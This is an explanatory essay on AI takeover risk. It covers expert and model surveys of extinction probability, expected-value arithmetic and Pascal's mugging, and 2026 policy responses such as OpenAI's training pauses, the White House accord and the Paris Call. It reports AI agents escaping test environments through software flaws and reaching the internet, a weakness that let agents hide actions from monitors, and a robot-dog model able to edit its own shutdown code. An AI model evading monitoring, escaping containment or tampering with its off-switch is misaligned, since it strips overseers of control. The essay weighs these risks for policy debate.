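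Selection can have a large effect on the results from other groups. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5 per cent, about three times the average among AI researchers. Slightly different wording and advances in AI between the two surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most.

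Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a mild selection bias among the experts. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easy to imagine AI changing it for the worse. Those who choose to work on AI safety have usually already decided that the danger is serious, and most of their colleagues agree. Forecasting also attracts many people who worry about threats to humanity. Their arguments may still be right, but we can't learn much from a poll of safety researchers about how convincing those arguments are to people who didn't already accept them.

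Ignorance could instead make the estimates too low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. An engineer who has never heard why a system might resist being switched off may give a low figure because he hasn't considered the question, or because he has good practical reasons for thinking the idea far-fetched.

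Some critics dismiss AI companies' warnings that their products might kill everyone as a way to advertise how powerful those products are. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, considers this implausible because the warnings encourage politicians to delay data centres and could hurt the companies' plans to sell shares. It adds that individual employees who speak out can gain book deals and jobs, though that doesn't make them wrong. The newsletter regards the fear as sincere but the percentages as guesswork.

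Asking language models instead doesn't avoid these problems. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8. Their answers were much closer together than those of the human researchers. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, but newer ones did not. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing what people had written, as shaped by their developers' training. Human experts also read published estimates. If their answers drift towards those figures, future surveys could show growing agreement even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

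## How much attention should an uncertain danger get?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can show which estimates of the danger are right. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a statement urging the world to treat human extinction through AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. As Veiga reports, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". An ambiguous danger can still be important, but the ambiguity makes it hard to say how much money and political effort it deserves compared with harms that people are suffering now.

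### Acting before there is proof

The case for early action is mostly about time. A takeover in Christiano's sense would be permanent, so nobody could study the first one and do better next time, as engineers do after a plane crash. It takes years to repair weak points in a power grid, train inspectors or negotiate a treaty. And there might be no conclusive evidence that a system could overpower people until it had done so. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose policies based on guesses about extinction, accept in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that concrete evidence may come too late.

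Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, argued in the Mail & Guardian that regulators need the power to act before greater AI autonomy becomes irreversible. He pointed out that insurance and financial regulation already account for unlikely catastrophes. Insurers in the European Union, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. But AI regulators have no equivalent of the long records of storms and claims that insurers work from.

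Proof of a danger may come too late, which is a good reason not to insist on it. But that can't justify acting on every warning, because it applies equally to an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a risk that governments don't worry much about. Unlike an alien invasion, superintelligence is something companies are openly trying to build, and their agents have already broken out of test environments. This partial evidence also lets a government act in stages, taking cheap precautions now and deciding in advance which incident or test result would justify expensive ones.

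Russell's hypothetical asteroid, due to hit the Earth in 2069, illustrates why a distant danger can need early work. The comparison is imperfect, partly because nobody can calculate the course of AI research the way astronomers calculate an orbit. AI is also something people choose to build, so developers could in principle decline to train the next system. But many people want what that system might do for them and would have to give it up, while deflecting an asteroid involves no such loss.

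Engineers can also practise deflecting asteroids on a harmless one. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Researchers can test safety methods on today's AI, but a method that works now might fail on a system that was much better at recognising when it was being tested.

### What the arithmetic can settle

One way to compare an uncertain danger with a certain one is to multiply the number of lives at stake by the probability of losing them. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A measure that cuts this risk by a tenth saves 8 million expected lives. If the risk is only 0.01 per cent, cutting it by a tenth saves 80,000.

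| Risk if nobody acts | Expected lives saved by cutting it by a tenth | Expected lives saved by cutting it by a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 800 |

A strong measure against a 0.01 per cent risk can save as many expected lives as a weak measure against a 1 per cent risk. So how well a measure works matters as much as how likely the disaster is, although public argument focuses mostly on the likelihood.

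If the measure costs a billion dollars, the same money could instead save about 200,000 lives through malaria nets, at the roughly 5,000 dollars per life that charity evaluators estimate. The AI measure does better than the nets if it cuts the risk by a tenth and the risk is above 0.025 per cent. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent and the median AI researcher's 5 per cent are both well above that, so the two could agree to pay for the measure, although they were estimating somewhat different events. If the measure cuts the risk by only a thousandth, the risk would have to be above 2.5 per cent, and the superforecaster should prefer the nets.

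A measure can also backfire, for instance by driving research into secret military laboratories. If it has a 40 per cent chance of lowering a 1 per cent risk by a tenth and a 60 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth, it adds 1.6 million expected deaths. If the risk were 0.01 per cent, the same measure would add only 16,000. Someone who thinks the danger is large therefore has more reason than a sceptic to worry about measures that backfire.

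These sums count only deaths, so they leave out a future in which everyone survives under machine rule. People will disagree about how bad that would be compared with extinction.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The same multiplication can lead to absurd conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made it sensible to believe in God. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him ten dollars. If you think there is a one in a billion chance that he can do it, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so by this arithmetic you should pay. If you reply that the chance is one in a trillion, he can raise the threat to a quadrillion people, and the expected loss is the same.

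Some arguments about AI are open to this objection. A few philosophers, including Bostrom, count all the people who might ever live if humanity survives, and conclude that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost any ordinary good deed. Anyone could then justify a favourite project by claiming that it lowers the risk by one part in a billion, and nobody could check.

The objection is much weaker at 1 per cent. Few people would board a plane that had a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and even a 0.01 per cent chance on each flight would ground an airline. People wear seat belts on short car trips, where their chance of dying is well under one in a million.

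It makes more sense to judge a small probability by the evidence for it than to ignore every probability below some limit. With a limit, the result depends on how people divide up the risk. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000, and 1,000 companies each run a system with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company could ignore its own risk, yet together they would create a risk of about 1 per cent. A mugger who threatens to use magic offers no evidence for the threat. The evidence about AI is too weak to support a particular number, but it is enough to distinguish the danger from the mugger's threat.

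### Do warnings about takeover distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead of fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people discuss risk in public, disagrees, arguing that the bigger the possible catastrophe, the lower the bar for paying attention to it. But that reply doesn't address the worry that attention is scarce, and that each headline about extinction makes people care less about, say, biased software that rejects their job applications.

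Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, the participants came from the United States and Britain, and their concern about current problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

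The word "automatically" is well chosen, because the experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about two things at once, at least soon after reading a headline, but they can't show how a budget gets divided. If a government institute has 100 researchers and assigns 60 of them to loss of control, it has 40 left for fraud, discrimination and everything else, however concerned each researcher feels.

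Events in the United States roughly indicate how politicians divide their attention. After the break-ins of summer 2026, members of Congress proposed bills on runaway AI but also planned legislation on data centres, jobs and civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Fear of rogue agents evidently didn't push the other subjects off the agenda. It may even have helped them by making AI an election issue, though nobody knows what Congress would have done without that fear.

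Campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the warnings to their own lives. Drawing partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they conclude that concern rises more when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people a more concrete example. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw the public's attention away from present harms.

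### Who gains from the fear?

Critics also suspect that talk of takeover serves AI companies. Big Technology argues that the warnings make poor advertising, but they could still help the biggest companies by leading to regulation. Strict rules can protect established developers from competition, because a company with thousands of employees can afford yearly audits and a large safety department, while a university group or a new firm may not be able to.

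Restrictions on publishing model weights are the clearest case of a precaution that burdens some people and benefits others. They would hurt people who rely on free models and help companies that sell access to their own. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a government could justify that sacrifice to the people who would have to make it, when the danger is speculative and the burden so uneven. A rule can still be good if a company profits from it, but legislators should find out whom it would hurt. Mandatory incident reports, for instance, would mostly embarrass the largest developers.

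Measures against a takeover could also concentrate power in a government. To make sure nobody trained a forbidden system, officials would have to watch every large data centre and might limit advanced AI to a few approved laboratories. Whoever controlled those laboratories would have the means for the AI-enabled coup that other researchers fear. The surveillance and licensing might also be hard to dismantle, so the argument from irreversibility counts against some of the remedies too.

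Narayanan and Kapoor think the habit of quoting probabilities of doom belongs to a view of AI safety that centres on extinction and superintelligence, and that this view is "actively counterproductive". They call for a broader, "big tent" movement instead. In their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, they had recommended resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb failures and attacks, whether from criminals, faulty software or rogue agents.

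We can build resilience without first settling how likely a takeover is, but resilience against today's attackers may be inadequate against a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody has given a coherent account of such a system. Someone who finds Christiano's account coherent will want other measures in addition to resilience.

### Measures that both sides can support

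People who put the risk at 0.01 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent can agree on precautions that are fairly cheap and also protect against crime and accidents.

If incident reporting rules require a company to disclose that its agents escaped, other companies can look for the same fault, and the victims can check their own systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and, as a result, notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations might never have found out on their own.

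Outside testing has also proved useful. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, but an inspector with a legal right to return could have done so.

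More secure infrastructure helps against every kind of intruder, from ordinary criminals to AI agents. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. An attacker could exploit it to run code on someone else's machine by sending malicious data. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version. They have since done so.

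A working off-switch is harder to build than it sounds. The shutdown button for Palisade's robot dog relied on code that the model could edit. Factory robots usually have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors without going through the control software. The equivalent for an agent is a control that ends its processes and cancels its passwords, kept where the agent can't reach it. Neither works on a copy running on someone else's computers. A flying drone also needs a way to land when the operator switches it off. A hospital that relies on an agent needs another way to do the agent's work, or its managers will hesitate to use the switch.

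### Slowing down

The sharpest disagreement is about whether to slow AI development. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If companies slowed down only after such a theft, an adversary could end up ahead. He thinks better security would take at least several months, possibly six to 12, and admits that few people share his view.

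Others want to go further. An American group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all development of the most advanced AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group's director hopes a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

Unlike filing an incident report, slowing AI development could cause many deaths if it delayed useful medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. If the delay also cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, it would save 8 million expected lives at a 1 per cent risk but 80,000 at 0.01 per cent. The delay is clearly worthwhile at the higher risk and clearly harmful at the lower one, so people considering a slowdown can't avoid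 arguing about the probability. These figures are illustrative, and both the medical and safety benefits could be far smaller.

A slowdown might not reduce the risk if only the careful companies took part and a careless one moved into the lead. Donald Trump, who sees AI as critical to global competition, makes a similar argument about countries. Christiano's proposal partly addresses this problem, because a rival can't steal an algorithm that nobody has invented. But a rival can still invent its own, and the pause then gives it time to catch up.

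### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

OpenAI did slow down, briefly and by its own decision. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's account of what it did next. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws. They moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

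The agents' success suggests the pause was necessary. OpenAI also said it found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while hiding from its monitors. But OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough, and 11 days is far less than the months Christiano thinks proper security would take.

In September, Amodei also called for the industry to slow down. On 29 September he, Altman and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. Each company promises to monitor its models, including for hacking, and to have an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor examines both, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.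 Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method, so one company could pass an easier audit than another.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. This will confuse readers who compare official documents with research papers, since the term now covers even the chatbot on a government website. A new Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

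French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers who signed it promised to publish their systems' known risks, build ways to interrupt the systems and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to put non-sensitive test results in a public collection.

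Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing a Canadian government statement, reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. So did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the six. The French presidency's announcement did not mention a timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

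Some laws bind AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Neither law forbids building superintelligence.

| Response | Status | If a company ignores it |
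|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 | Voluntary | OpenAI itself decides when to resume |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary | No announced penalty |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | The European Commission can impose fines |
| California's law on advanced AI | Binding | Fines of up to a million dollars per violation |
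| Federal bills in the US Congress | Proposals | Nothing until they become law |

The federal bills vary widely in strictness. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsor plans to push in the new Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, pausing advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Even the more modest bills risk concentrating power, because a secretary who could stop a company's work without review might use that power against a political opponent.

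Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members who want to write AI safety bills. They also report that a Democrat was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without its Republican co-author. In early December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, although 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.
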